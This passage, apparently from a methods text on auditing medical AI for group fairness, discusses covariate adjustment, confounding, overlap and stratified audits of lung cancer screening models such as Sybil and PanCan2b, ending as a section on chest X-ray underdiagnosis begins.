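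Drawing a graph makes the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to judge which differences between groups are fair. In 2023, McCradden and colleagues proposed one framework for this, JustEFAB (Justice, Equity, Fairness and Anti-Bias). It covers the whole life of a medical model and draws on medical ethics, research ethics, feminist philosophy of science and theories of justice. Its central concept is ethically significant bias, which Gaur and colleagues describe as a performance gap that would systematically worsen a group's treatment because of its members' identity rather than their clinical need.

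Under this approach, an auditor adjusts for factors that reflect clinical need, then asks why each factor is linked to the group. Gaur and colleagues apply the framework to lung screening models. They treat a gap as unfair if the factor that explains it is unrelated to lung cancer risk, or if selection rather than biology links that factor to the group. Unequal access to healthcare is an example of selection because it affects who has a scan and so who appears in the data.

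Selection can create a link where none existed. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a family history of lung cancer, while 50% of one group and 20% of the other smoke heavily, regardless of family history. A programme admits anyone with either risk factor. It admits 55% of the group that smokes more, and 18% of those admitted (10 in 55) have a family history. It admits 28% of the other group, and 36% of those admitted (10 in 28) have a family history. An auditor who saw only the programme's data might conclude that lung cancer runs in families twice as often in the group that smokes less.

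Auditors are right to ask why a factor is linked to a group, but the answer may be neither biology nor selection. Men's heavier smoking, for example, is mainly a social difference that existed before any trial recruited them, and it has a large and real effect on clinical need. Someone applying the framework still has to decide what to do about such differences.

Jackson deals with them more directly. He calls a covariate (a recorded characteristic of a patient) allowable if differences in it are a fair reason for the groups' results to differ. To measure a disparity, one compares the groups at each level of the allowable covariates and averages the differences, using the same mix of levels for both groups:

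Adjusted gap = Σₐ [average in group 1 at level a − average in group 2 at level a] × P(a)

Here P(a) is the share of all patients at level a. In the screening example, half of the 2,000 people are younger, so if age is the only allowable covariate, the gap is 0.5 × (28 − 19) + 0.5 × (48 − 39) = 9 points. The formula leaves out factors that are not allowable, so their contribution to the disparity remains in the result.

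Which factors are allowable depends on what is being compared. Jackson's example compares both whether doctors intensify treatment for high blood pressure and whether patients still have it six months later. He treats age and sex as allowable for both comparisons. He treats diabetes and initial blood pressure as allowable only for the treatment decisions, because doctors should take them into account. Black patients have more diabetes partly because they have had worse access to care, and good care can limit the effects of diabetes, so adjusting the six-month results for it would remove part of the injustice the study is meant to measure. He treats education and private insurance as allowable for neither comparison, because treatment should not depend on them.

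The same reasoning could resolve much of the disagreement about smoking in model audits. An auditor who wants to know whether a programme offers scans according to need can adjust for smoking, because offering a scan is a medical decision and smoking is a legitimate reason for it. If the auditor instead wants to know which group is left with more undiagnosed cancers, the question is about a health outcome, and the auditor should not adjust for smoking.

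Jackson adds that the purpose of the comparison matters. If a regulator ranked clinics by racial disparities without adjusting for existing illness, clinics that served sicker patients could look worse and might start to avoid complicated cases. Similarly, if buyers judged developers only by unadjusted gaps between groups, a developer might have a reason to test a model on unusually healthy patients.

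### What the adjusted gap measures

Auditors often adjust with a regression, an equation that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. The coefficient for race is the difference between racial groups that remains when the other factors in the equation are equal. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, explain that the coefficient's causal meaning depends on whether the equation controls for socioeconomic status early or later in life. Auditors therefore can't assume that the coefficient is the effect of race.

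If a regression controls for family income in childhood, under strong assumptions the race coefficient estimates the inequality that would remain if racial groups had grown up with equal incomes. If it also controls for adult income, the coefficient estimates what would remain if their adult incomes were equal as well. This second estimate leaves out any harm that childhood poverty did by lowering adult income. Pack-years at age 60 reflect decades of a person's life, so adjusting for them likewise leaves out any harm that disadvantage did by leading people to smoke.

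Even this reading requires more than matching strata. Jackson warns that a disparity can shrink after adjustment because of confounding, selection or errors in the data, so the change does not prove that intervening on the factor would reduce the disparity. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* calls an adjusted racial comparison a "controlled difference" rather than a treatment effect, because nobody can assign a person's race. An adjusted gap in an audit should be interpreted with the same caution.

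### Does adjustment explain away inequity?

Critics object that adjustment can remove an injustice from the results without making anyone better off. Jackson argues similarly that adjusting for diabetes, low education and lack of insurance "artefactually diminishes the amount of unjust difference". In the screening example, adjusting for age and smoking removes the gap, but 360 of the 1,000 healthy early leavers still face an unnecessary scan, compared with 310 of the others. If disadvantage led them to smoke, the model's false alarms are a further harm of that disadvantage.

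The usual reply is to report both the crude and the adjusted gap. Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding adjusted comparisons to the crude ones, and choosing the factors to adjust for based on knowledge of what causes what. Reporting both answers much of the objection, because the two gaps are relevant to different remedies. An adjusted gap of zero suggests that the model gives early leavers no special treatment that could be removed. A crude gap of 5 points may still be a reason to reduce the harm of false alarms, or to help people stop smoking.

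But publishing both figures does not settle which matters more. The claim that smoking "explains" a gap is statistical, but readers can easily mistake it for a moral one. The auditor's calculation cannot determine whether society should accept the extra false alarms.

### Controlling for too little and too much

The choice of factors can also cause statistical errors, and *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite ones that arise in studies of discrimination.

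Omitted-variable bias occurs when a relevant factor differs between the groups but is missing from the comparison. For example, a bank may consider applicants' payment histories. If these histories differ by race and the researcher has no record of them, the bank may appear to discriminate when it does not. The same could happen in screening. Suppose men and women smoke equally, and a scan-reading model wrongly flags 50% of healthy people who have done dusty work and 10% of other healthy people. If 40% of the men and 10% of the women have done such work, the false positive rates are 26% for men and 14% for women. Adjusting for work history would remove this 12-point gap, but adjusting for smoking would leave it unchanged.

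Included-variable bias occurs when a comparison controls for something that should not have influenced the decision. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that the requirement had little to do with job performance and was illegal. If 60% of White employees and 20% of Black employees had diplomas, and the company promoted half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else, it would promote 30% of White employees and 10% of Black employees. The diploma rule would cause this entire disparity, but a researcher who controlled for diplomas would not find it, because diploma holders in both groups would be promoted at the same rate.

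A medical model could do something similar if it gave higher scores to patients who had visited a clinic more often. If the number of visits reflected access to care rather than illness, adjusting for visits would hide the harm to people with poor access.

Smoking, age and BMI predict disease better than a diploma predicted job performance, but adjusting for them carries a milder form of the same risk. Suppose a lung model greatly overestimates the risk of heavy smoking. Heavy smokers in every group receive the same inflated scores, so comparing them across groups doesn't reveal the error, even though a group with more heavy smokers gets more false alarms. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a very poor model can pass an adjusted comparison in this way. An auditor should therefore check calibration within each stratum as well as the gap between groups.

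Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression to avoid both errors. They first use all available information, including group membership, to estimate each person's risk. They then compare decisions about people with the same estimated risk, controlling for nothing else. A diploma would affect that comparison only to the extent that it predicted job performance. Finally, they test how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

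One test of the method used 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Among people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than White people. These disparities were substantially larger than those from a standard regression that controlled for every recorded factor, so controlling for too much had hidden a large part of the disparities.

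In a diabetes audit, this method would treat a South Asian patient with a BMI of 23.9 the same as an otherwise identical White patient with a BMI of 30. That seems right for deciding whom to test. However, the auditor needs a good estimate of risk that does not just copy the model under audit, and small groups may not provide enough data for one. Any errors in how doctors recorded smoking, BMI or the disease also affect the estimate.

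### Checking for overlap

Even a well-chosen risk factor can't be used to compare groups that have no levels of it in common. Overlap means that each level of the factor includes patients from both groups. Statisticians also call this common support or, in a related sense, positivity.

In *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021) give an example of what happens without adjustment. They used data from 320 people in Pune, India, to train models that help family doctors diagnose lung diseases from a questionnaire and a peak flow meter, which measures how fast a person can breathe out. The model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), lasting lung damage that makes breathing difficult, had an AUROC of 0.936 for women and 0.885 for men.

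The researchers first checked whether the mix of men and women in the training data had caused the gap. They varied the share of women from 50% down to 12.5%, with 1,000 rounds of training and testing, and the model's accuracy hardly changed. They then looked at risk factors. About 55% of the men smoked, and none of the women did. Smoking also had a large coefficient in the model, so they suggested that it was the main reason for the gap.

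This is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it because they include no women who smoked to compare with the men who did. A regression would still produce an estimate for women smokers, but only by assuming that smoking affects women's results the same way it affects men's. Because every smoker was a man, the model's coefficient for smoking may also include other differences between men and women, unless the model used sex as an input.

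Fletcher and colleagues argue that the model performed better for women because the women varied less. This explanation is incomplete, because a narrower range of risk normally lowers AUROC. Smoking could still be responsible if, for example, the model gave it too much weight and ranked healthy men who smoked above men with COPD who did not.

An auditor could still make one comparison, between the 132 women, none of whom smoked, and the roughly 77 of 171 men who did not smoke. Jackson notes that using one group's mix of factors as the standard, rather than the mix of both groups together, can reduce the overlap needed. Here the standard would be the women's mix, so the result would apply only to non-smokers. The study probably included too few non-smoking men with COPD for this comparison, because only 47 people in the whole study had the disease.

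The study also found a somewhat higher AUROC for people of higher socioeconomic status. Most of them did not smoke, while about half of the people of lower status did. Fletcher and colleagues could at least have compared non-smokers across the two groups. Instead, they inferred from the smoking rates that smoking probably caused this gap too. They later treated smoking as the established cause of the model's bias and concluded that the bias could not be mitigated, which goes beyond their evidence.

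A lack of overlap can make adjustment appear to succeed. Suppose an auditor reweights the patients in the Pune study so that the whole sample has the same smoking rate as the men, and then compares it with the men. Smokers make up 55% of the weighted sample and all of them are men, so for that share of the sample the auditor is comparing men with themselves. Pfohl and colleagues show that if risk factors identify a patient's group almost perfectly, adjusting for them will seem to explain any gap, whatever its cause.

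### Choosing the factors in advance

An auditor can reduce these problems by settling the following points in order.

1. List the candidate factors. These include anything known to affect the disease and anything likely to affect the model's score. Relevant factors that nobody recorded, such as dusty work, belong on the list because they limit what the audit can conclude.

2. State the causal role of each factor. For smoking, this means writing down whether the groups differ because of recruitment, social position or something else, and whether the question concerns a medical decision or a health outcome. If two accounts are plausible, the auditor can plan to report the result both with and without the factor.

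3. Tabulate each factor by group, separately for patients with and without the disease. For a gap in sensitivity, only the smoking histories of people with the disease matter.

4. Check the overlap at each level. Two groups may both contain many heavy smokers, but if one has only three heavy smokers with cancer, their sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The auditor may have to combine levels, or limit the comparison to the levels that the groups share and state which patients it leaves out.

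5. Fix the list of factors and the cut-offs before calculating any adjusted gap. Three factors allow eight possible lists, including the empty one. In the screening example, two factors were enough to produce gaps of 5, 9, −4 and 0 points, so an auditor who chose the list afterwards could also choose the conclusion. If a good reason to add a factor emerges later, the auditor can report that result separately and say that it was not part of the original plan.

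## Comparing groups within strata: lung cancer screening models

Stratification is the simplest way to adjust a gap between two groups for a risk factor such as pack-years. An auditor divides the patients into strata by that factor and compares the groups within each stratum. Gaur and colleagues did this for three lung cancer models and published the figures for every stratum, so readers can check the conclusions against them.

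### The three models

PanCan2b is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. It uses the person's age, sex and family history of lung cancer, whether the scan shows emphysema (lasting damage to the air sacs of the lungs), and the number, size, type, position and edges of the nodules. Its developers fitted it to 7,008 nodules from a Canadian screening study.

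Venkadesh21 is a neural network that uses only a small block of the scan around each nodule, and people must mark the nodules first. *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021) describes its training on 16,077 nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, 1,249 of them malignant. On scans from a Danish trial, it had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the PanCan model. Sybil uses the whole scan and doesn't need the nodules marked.

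Gaur and colleagues used Sybil's predicted risk for the first year, because the other two models estimate whether a nodule is already cancerous. For those two, they gave each scan the score of its most suspicious nodule. They left out scans used to train Sybil, and scored each scan with a version of Venkadesh21 that had not been trained on it. Of the remaining 5,911 scans, 581 came from people diagnosed with lung cancer.

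### From crude gaps to strata

The audit had two stages. The first was the subgroup comparison described earlier, which produced these crude gaps among others.

| Model | Groups compared | AUROC | Sensitivity at 90% overall specificity | Specificity at 90% overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | Women / men | 0.88 / 0.81 | 66% / 53% | 56% / 46% |
| PanCan2b | Women / men | 0.78 / 0.79 | 47% / 33% | 37% / 50% |
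| Venkadesh21 | White / Black | 0.89 / 0.82 | 69% / 39% | 66% / 73% |
| Sybil | BMI 25 or more / under 25 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 58% / 59% | 53% / 46% |
| PanCan2b | BMI 25 or more / under 25 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 37% / 41% | 47% / 39% |
| PanCan2b | Finished high school / did not | 0.78 / 0.78 | 39% / 41% | 45% / 36% |
| Venkadesh21 | Finished high school / did not | 0.89 / 0.85 | 68% / 68% | 67% / 55% |
| Sybil | Finished high school / did not | 0.85 / 0.82 | 59% / 56% | 51% / 36% |

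PanCan2b's gap between the sexes arises because the formula gives a woman about 1.8 times the odds of cancer of an otherwise identical man, so it flags more women whether or not they have cancer. AUROC is almost the same for both sexes because adding the same amount to every woman's score doesn't change the ranking among women.

In the second stage, Gaur and colleagues looked for risk factors that could explain some of these gaps. The candidates included features of the nodules and scans, smoking habits, past illnesses and hazardous jobs. For each pair of groups, they picked the ten factors whose prevalence differed most between the groups. They split most numerical factors into two strata at the median and repeated the comparison in each stratum.

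They ruled out a factor as a confounder of a gap if the gap persisted in either stratum. An AUROC gap persisted if its p-value stayed below 0.05, and a gap in sensitivity or specificity persisted if the two groups' confidence intervals still did not overlap. They considered a factor a potential confounder only if the gap shrank and lost its significance in both strata. They then used the JustEFAB framework to judge whether the factor made the gap fair.

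Choosing factors by prevalence alone shows whether a factor differs between the groups, but not whether it affects the disease or the model's errors. Pipe smoking was selected for the comparison of men and women because few women had ever smoked a pipe, but nodule size was not, although it has a very large effect on false positives.

### Sybil's gap between women and men

Men in the trial had smoked more than women, so smoking was a plausible confounder. The table shows Sybil's AUROC within strata of smoking, BMI and height.

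| Stratum | Men: cancer scans | Women: cancer scans | Men: AUROC | Women: AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 337 | 244 | 0.81 | 0.88 | < 0.001 |
| 55 pack-years or fewer | 141 | 144 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| More than 55 pack-years | 196 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.90 | < 0.001 |
| BMI under 25 | 92 | 117 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.009 |
| BMI 25 or more | 245 | 127 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 68 inches or shorter | 80 | 234 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
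| Taller than 68 inches | 257 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

The gap is at least as large as the crude gap in three of the four smoking and BMI strata. Among lighter smokers the gap is 0.06 and is just short of statistical significance, but that stratum contains only about half the cancers, which is enough to explain the higher p-value.

The sensitivity results show more clearly why smoking does not explain the gap. At the threshold for 90% overall specificity, Sybil found 54% of the cancers in men with more than 55 pack-years and 52% in other men. If the men with cancer had included the same proportion of heavier smokers as the women, sensitivity for men would still have been 53%, compared with 66% for women. Smoking differs between the sexes but hardly affects how often Sybil misses cancer in men, so it meets only one of the two conditions for a confounder.

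False positives depend somewhat more on smoking. At the threshold for 90% overall sensitivity, Sybil's specificity was 43% for men who had smoked more and 49% for men who had smoked less. If healthy men had the same smoking mix as the women, their specificity would rise from 46% to 47%, narrowing the gap between men and women from 10 points to 9.

Venkadesh21 had an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes on the same scans. If men's smoking made their cancers harder to tell from harmless nodules, it would probably affect this model too. Gaur and colleagues suggest that analysing only the nodules may help avoid a sex gap. They also suspect that Sybil uses signs of a person's sex or size elsewhere in the scan, although they did not test this.

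### Height, the factor that did reduce the gap

Height was the only one of the ten factors for which the AUROC gap was not significant in either stratum. But 76% of the men and only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches. The taller stratum had ten cancer scans from women, so the confidence interval for their AUROC ran from 0.69 to 0.96. With so little overlap in height between men and women, the p-value of 0.63 is weak evidence about whether a gap exists.

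The gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.04 in each stratum. The average of the two estimates, weighted by precision, is a height-adjusted gap of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.10. Height could therefore account for all of the gap or none of it. Men's median height was seven inches greater than women's, so even in the shorter stratum the men were probably taller than the women, which makes that comparison imperfect.

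Gaur and colleagues decline to call height a confounder because it has no strong link with lung cancer risk. Their reason is relevant to whether height could justify the gap, since being tall is not a clinical need. But height could still contribute to the gap by affecting the image. Sybil had an AUROC of 0.80 for taller participants and 0.87 for shorter ones.

Body size could plausibly affect Sybil's scores through the scan image. Simon, Mikhael and colleagues (2023), in *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*, tested Sybil on 10,573 screening scans from two Boston hospitals. The reconstructed images covered an average diameter of 426 mm for men and 395 mm for women, and the scanners used a higher X-ray tube current for men. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* cites evidence that Sybil's scores change with how a scanner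 reconstructs an image, including slice thickness. If body size does affect Sybil in this way, that would be a technical fault to fix, and comparing people of the same height would help to find it.

### Venkadesh21 and race

At the threshold for 90% overall specificity, Venkadesh21 detected 69% of cancers in White participants and 39% in Black participants (11 of 28 scans, confidence interval 23% to 59%). At the other two thresholds, the gaps were 8 and 14 percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

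Black participants had smoked less than White participants (a median of 43 pack-years against 51), yet 15% of their scans came from people with cancer, compared with 10% of White participants' scans. Heavier smoking therefore cannot explain their higher cancer rate. More of them were still smoking (about 69% against 50%), which might explain part of it. *Novel risk models based on screening history results*, an analysis of the same trial, notes that researchers have often found racial differences in lung cancer risk among people with equal smoking histories.

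Lighter smoking among Black participants accounts for about one point of the 30-point gap in sensitivity between White and Black participants. Among people with 55 pack-years or fewer, sensitivity was 67% for White participants and 35% (8 of 23 scans) for Black participants. Above that level, it was 71% for White participants and 60% (3 of 5 scans) for Black participants. If the White participants with cancer had smoked as little as the Black participants, sensitivity for them would have been 68% instead of 69%.

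Gaur and colleagues conclude that the gap is unfair and was likely caused by the small number of Black participants in the training data, about 3%. The stratified comparisons can't establish that cause, because ruling out ten factors one by one doesn't rule out other explanations. The researchers looked for differences in the type and size of nodules, but had too few scans from Black participants to reach a conclusion.

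Evidence from another model makes their explanation more plausible. *A hybrid computer vision model to predict lung cancer in diverse populations* (2026) describes a model that combines clinical data with features from CT scans. Its AUROC was 0.78–0.91 in the national trial, depending on the year of prediction, but 0.63–0.72 for Black participants in a hospital cohort. After the developers retrained it on data from Black and other patients at that hospital, its AUROC on the hospital's held-out scans, with all groups combined, rose from 0.68–0.80 to 0.70–0.87. This suggests that training data affected the model's performance, but the figures do not show whether retraining closed the racial gap.

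Sybil's results are more encouraging but also less certain than they look. *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk* (Behrman, 2025) reports a test on 2,092 people in Chicago, 62% of whom were Black. AUROC for one-year risk was 0.94, and performance remained strong among Black participants alone, but the whole study had only 68 cancers. In the national trial, Gaur and colleagues found no substantial racial gap for Sybil, although its sensitivity at the stricter threshold was 43% for Black participants and 59% for White participants. A 16-point gap would matter a great deal if it were real, but 28 cancer scans are too few to tell whether it is.

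### When the gap differs between strata

High blood pressure was among the ten factors for race because 54% of Black participants had been diagnosed with it, compared with 33% of White participants.

| | White: cancer scans | White: sensitivity | Black: cancer scans | Black: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 196 | 65% | 16 | 19% |
| No hypertension | 329 | 71% | 12 | 67% |

The gap is 46 points among people with hypertension and 4 points among those without. AUROC also differed more between Black and White participants with hypertension (0.73 and 0.87) than between those without it (0.93 and 0.90). Gaur and colleagues concluded that hypertension did not confound the gap, because the gap persisted in one stratum.

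Statisticians call this pattern, in which the gap differs between strata, effect modification or interaction. It differs from confounding, and either can occur without the other, but the data here suggest some of both.

Giving both groups the same rate of hypertension shows the confounding. If the Black participants with cancer had hypertension as often as the White ones did, sensitivity for them would be 49%, and the gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 20. If the White participants with cancer had the Black participants' higher rate, the gap would be 28 points. Both figures are valid, because when a gap differs between strata, the adjusted gap depends on which group's mix of strata the auditor uses as the standard. A single number is therefore a poor summary, and the auditor should report the gap in each stratum.

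The difference may also be due to chance. The auditor can test for interaction by comparing the two gaps directly, instead of noting that one is significant and the other isn't. An approximate test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for sensitivity and 0.07 for AUROC. Hypertension was one of ten factors, and the sensitivity result rests on 3 of 16 scans compared with 8 of 12. There is no obvious reason why blood pressure would change how a nodule looks. The pattern is worth checking on new data, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the model performs poorly for Black patients with hypertension in particular.

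### Where adjustment changed the conclusion

Gaur and colleagues found potential confounders for two of the gaps. Emphysema might explain Sybil's gap between BMI groups, and both age and nodule size appeared to explain PanCan2b's higher false positive rate among people who had not finished high school.

Emphysema was visible in the scans of 47% of people with a BMI under 25 and 32% of those with a higher BMI. Sybil's AUROC was lower for people with emphysema than for those without it. Among people with emphysema, it was 0.78 for the lower-BMI group and 0.81 for the higher-BMI group (p = 0.44). Among people without emphysema, it was 0.84 and 0.88 (p = 0.10). The gap between BMI groups was no longer statistically significant in either stratum, but it had only shrunk from 0.05 to 0.03 among people with emphysema and 0.04 among those without it.

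The published strata let us calculate how much of each specificity gap a factor accounts for. The adjusted gap in this table is the gap that would remain if, among people without cancer, the group with more false positives had the same mix of that factor as the other group. All gaps are in percentage points, at the threshold for 90% overall sensitivity.

| Model and groups | Factor | Crude gap | Adjusted gap | Did the audit call it a confounder? |
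|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil, sex | Pack-years | 10 | 9 | No |
| Sybil, BMI | Emphysema | 7 | 5 | Possibly |
| PanCan2b, education | Age | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| PanCan2b, education | Nodule size | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Venkadesh21, education | Nodule size | 12 | 9 | No |
| Sybil, education | Nodule size | 15 | 12 | No |

The claim that age explains the specificity gap for PanCan2b is wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated. Age and nodule size were both judged to explain the gap, although adjusting for age removed about one point of it and adjusting for nodule size removed about six. The specificities were 40% and 33% for people over 61, and 52% and 42% for younger people, so a gap of 7 to 10 points remained at both ages. Age met the criterion because the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. They were wide because only 360 scans came from people who had neither cancer nor a high school diploma,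 and these were then split by age. Combining the two age strata gives an adjusted gap of 8 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 14.

Requiring two intervals not to overlap is also a strict test of whether two figures differ. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the p-value for the difference is below about 0.006. An auditor who treats overlap as evidence that a gap has gone will often wrongly attribute the gap to confounding.

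Nodule size is a more convincing explanation. Among people without cancer, PanCan2b's specificity was about 90% for nodules of up to 6 mm and below 16% for larger ones, regardless of education. People without a diploma more often had the larger nodules (71% against 63%). Gaur and colleagues considered the resulting gap in specificity fair because larger nodules are more likely to be malignant.

This conclusion also needs to be checked by comparing predicted with observed risk among people with large nodules, separately for each education group. Nodule size affects PanCan2b's score so strongly that people with nodules of similar size tend to have similar scores. Comparing them would therefore shrink the gap even if large nodules were less dangerous in people who had not finished school, perhaps because dusty work had caused more of these nodules.

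Gaur and colleagues did not apply the second stage to some crude gaps. They could have stratified the age gap by nodule size or pack-years in the same way, and looked for confounders of PanCan2b's 13-point specificity gap between women and men.

### Differences that remain inside a stratum

Splitting smokers at 55 pack-years puts someone who smoked 56 pack-years in the same stratum as someone who smoked 120. If men are more common at the top of that stratum, comparing men and women within it still partly compares heavier smokers with lighter ones, which is called residual confounding. In a made-up example with 1,000 healthy men and 1,000 healthy women, the model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same smoking history.

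| Pack-years | Wrongly flagged | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 | 20% | 200 | 400 |
| 41–55 | 30% | 300 | 300 |
| 56–80 | 40% | 250 | 200 |
| More than 80 | 60% | 250 | 100 |

The false positive rate is 38% for men and 31% for women, a crude gap of 7 points. A single split at 55 pack-years leaves gaps of 1.7 and 3.3 points in the two strata, or 2.4 points on average. The gap disappears only when all four strata are used. The statistician William Cochran calculated in 1968 that, under fairly general conditions, two equal strata remove about 64% of this kind of bias and five remove about 90%.

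Residual confounding is a reason to be careful about every "no" in the earlier table. But smoking is still unlikely to explain Sybil's sex gap, because men's sensitivity differed by only two points between the lighter and heavier smoking strata. Splitting the strata further is much more worthwhile for a factor that has a large effect across the median, such as nodule size.

Auditors can also choose cut-offs with a medical meaning. *External testing of a deep learning model for lung cancer risk*, a study of Sybil in 18,057 people, followed American eligibility rules for screening and separated people with at least 20 pack-years from those who had smoked little or never. There were only 24 cancers among the heavier smokers and 41 among the others, so finer strata would have left very few cancers to compare. Most audits face the same trade-off between finer strata and having enough cases.

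Gaur and colleagues also considered only one factor at a time, which is a weakness, as the example of people who left school early showed. But testing Sybil's ten factors jointly would require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strata, and there were only 581 cancer scans. Gaur and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few cancers to combine several factors, particularly for race.

### Pooling the strata

It is better to use the same data to estimate one adjusted gap from all the strata, with a confidence interval, and then test whether the gap differs between strata. For Sybil and smoking, 57% of the scans came from people with 55 pack-years or fewer. Using the formula given earlier, the adjusted AUROC gap between women and men is 0.57 × 0.06 + 0.43 × 0.10 = 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.12. This estimate is more informative than two p-values, one on each side of 0.05.

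The gap was 0.04 larger among heavier smokers, but the interval for that difference is roughly −0.04 to 0.12. There is no good evidence that smoking changes the gap, so pooling the strata is reasonable.

Weighting each stratum by its share of patients estimates the gap for everyone in the audit. Giving more weight to the strata with more precise estimates, as in the height calculation, produces a narrower interval but makes sense only if the gap is similar in all strata. Within a stratum, AUROC compares heavier smokers with each other or lighter smokers with each other. It leaves out every pair that mixes the two, so under either method the pooled AUROC gap is not quite the crude gap with smoking removed. Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem, because each group's overall figure is an average over its strata.

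Pooling also reduces the number of separate tests. The first stage alone included 21 comparisons of AUROC, one for each combination of seven characteristics and three models, so about one would be significant by chance if no gaps existed. Chance is unlikely to explain Sybil's sex gap, which has a p-value below 0.001. The second stage added 20 comparisons for each gap. In one of them, Sybil's AUROC was 0.97 for women who had smoked a pipe, significantly higher than for men who had (p = 0.002), based on five cancer scans.

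The rule makes chance findings matter more. Even if a factor fully explained a gap, each stratum would still have a 5% chance of a significant result, so with two strata the auditor would wrongly decide about one time in ten that the factor was not a confounder. In small strata the opposite mistake is more likely, as with age and PanCan2b.

All of these intervals are probably too narrow, because the 5,911 scans came from 3,492 people. Two scans of the same person a year apart provide less information than scans of two people, but the AUROC test treats all scans as independent. If repeat scans added no information, the intervals would be about 30% wider. The intervals for Sybil's sex gap and the racial gap in Venkadesh21's sensitivity would still exclude zero, though the latter would stretch from about 6 to 54 percentage points. Simon and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping scans by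 participant when they resampled their data.

### Why earlier studies found no sex gap

Sybil's developers had found similar performance regardless of sex, age and smoking history, according to Mass General's summary of their work, *New AI Tool Predicts Six-Year Lung Cancer Risk*. In the Boston hospitals, Simon and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes for cancer within a year. A confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.06 to 0.07, so their study cannot rule out a modest gap.

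The choice of scans could explain some of the disagreement. Gaur and colleagues audited scans from a dataset of people with visible nodules, whereas many scans in Sybil's original test set had none. Scans without nodules are easy to rank as low risk, which raises AUROC. *Sybil* reports an AUROC of 0.92 for one-year risk on the trial's held-out scans, well above the audit's figure for either sex. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* tested the model only on patients with persistent nodules and found an AUROC of 0.67. A weakness in judging men's nodules could therefore be hard to detect in a test set with many nodule-free scans.

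The difference in how the studies defined cancer may matter more. Gaur and colleagues used Sybil's one-year score, but labelled a scan malignant if the person was diagnosed with lung cancer, without requiring the diagnosis to come within a year. Their test therefore partly measures how well the score predicts later cancers. Simon and colleagues found a sex difference in predicting cancer within six years, with an AUROC of 0.88 for women and 0.79 for men (p = 0.009). These values are close to the audit's 0.88 and 0.81, so the studies' results may agree much better than their conclusions suggest.

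The Boston patients also provide an independent check on smoking, because men and women there had the same median of 40 pack-years and almost the same average age. The sex gap at six years still appeared. Simon and colleagues suggest that lung cancer may grow more slowly in women, which would give Sybil more time to detect early signs. Only 217 of their scans had a full six years of follow-up, so this is still a hypothesis. A simple next step would be to relabel the 5,911 trial scans, counting only cancers diagnosed within a year. If the sex gap disappeared, the timing of the diagnoses would explain it better than any of the ten factors in the audit.

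## Matching and resampling: age in chest X-ray and influenza models

Splitting patients into age strata gives an auditor several gaps between groups, one per stratum, each based on fewer cases than the full dataset. To get a single comparison, the auditor can instead give both groups the same age distribution and then calculate each measure once per group. Matching does this by leaving some people out, and resampling does it by counting some people more than once.

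Suppose a chest X-ray model labels 30% of sick patients under 60 as healthy, but only 15% of older sick patients. These rates are the same in groups A and B, but the sick patients in group B are younger.

| Comparison | A: under 60 | A: 60 or over | A: wrongly called healthy | B: under 60 | B: 60 or over | B: wrongly called healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 600 | 18.75% | 120 | 80 | 24% |
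| Matched | 120 | 80 | 24% | 120 | 80 | 24% |
| Resampled to A's ages | 200 | 600 | 18.75% | 200 | 600 | 18.75% |

To match the groups, the auditor pairs each sick patient in group B with a different, randomly chosen sick patient from group A in the same age band, then drops everyone in group A who has no partner. Here, this discards 600 of group A's 800 patients, and the result describes people with group B's ages.

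To resample, the auditor chooses a target mix of ages, in this case group A's. The auditor then draws patients from group B at random, putting each one back after the draw, until there are 200 younger and 600 older ones. Each of the 80 older patients in group B appears 7.5 times on average. By a standard formula for unequal weights, the 800 rows contain about as much information as 130 separate patients. A confidence interval that treated all 800 rows as different people would be less than half as wide as it should be.

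To compare sensitivity, the auditor must match the people with the disease on age. If one group tends to fall ill younger, matching all patients on age can still leave the sick patients in one group younger than those in the other. Wide age bands also leave residual confounding, as wide bands of pack-years do.

### A finding about missed disease

Age is central to a dispute about chest X-ray models that began with Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks that took only images as input, using three American datasets separately and combined. MIMIC-CXR had 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, CheXpert had 223,648 from Stanford, and a third dataset had 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health's research hospital.

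The labels came from radiologists' reports, mostly through software that searched the text for diseases. An X-ray counted as "no finding" if none of the disease labels was positive. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They used one threshold for all groups, chosen to give the best F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

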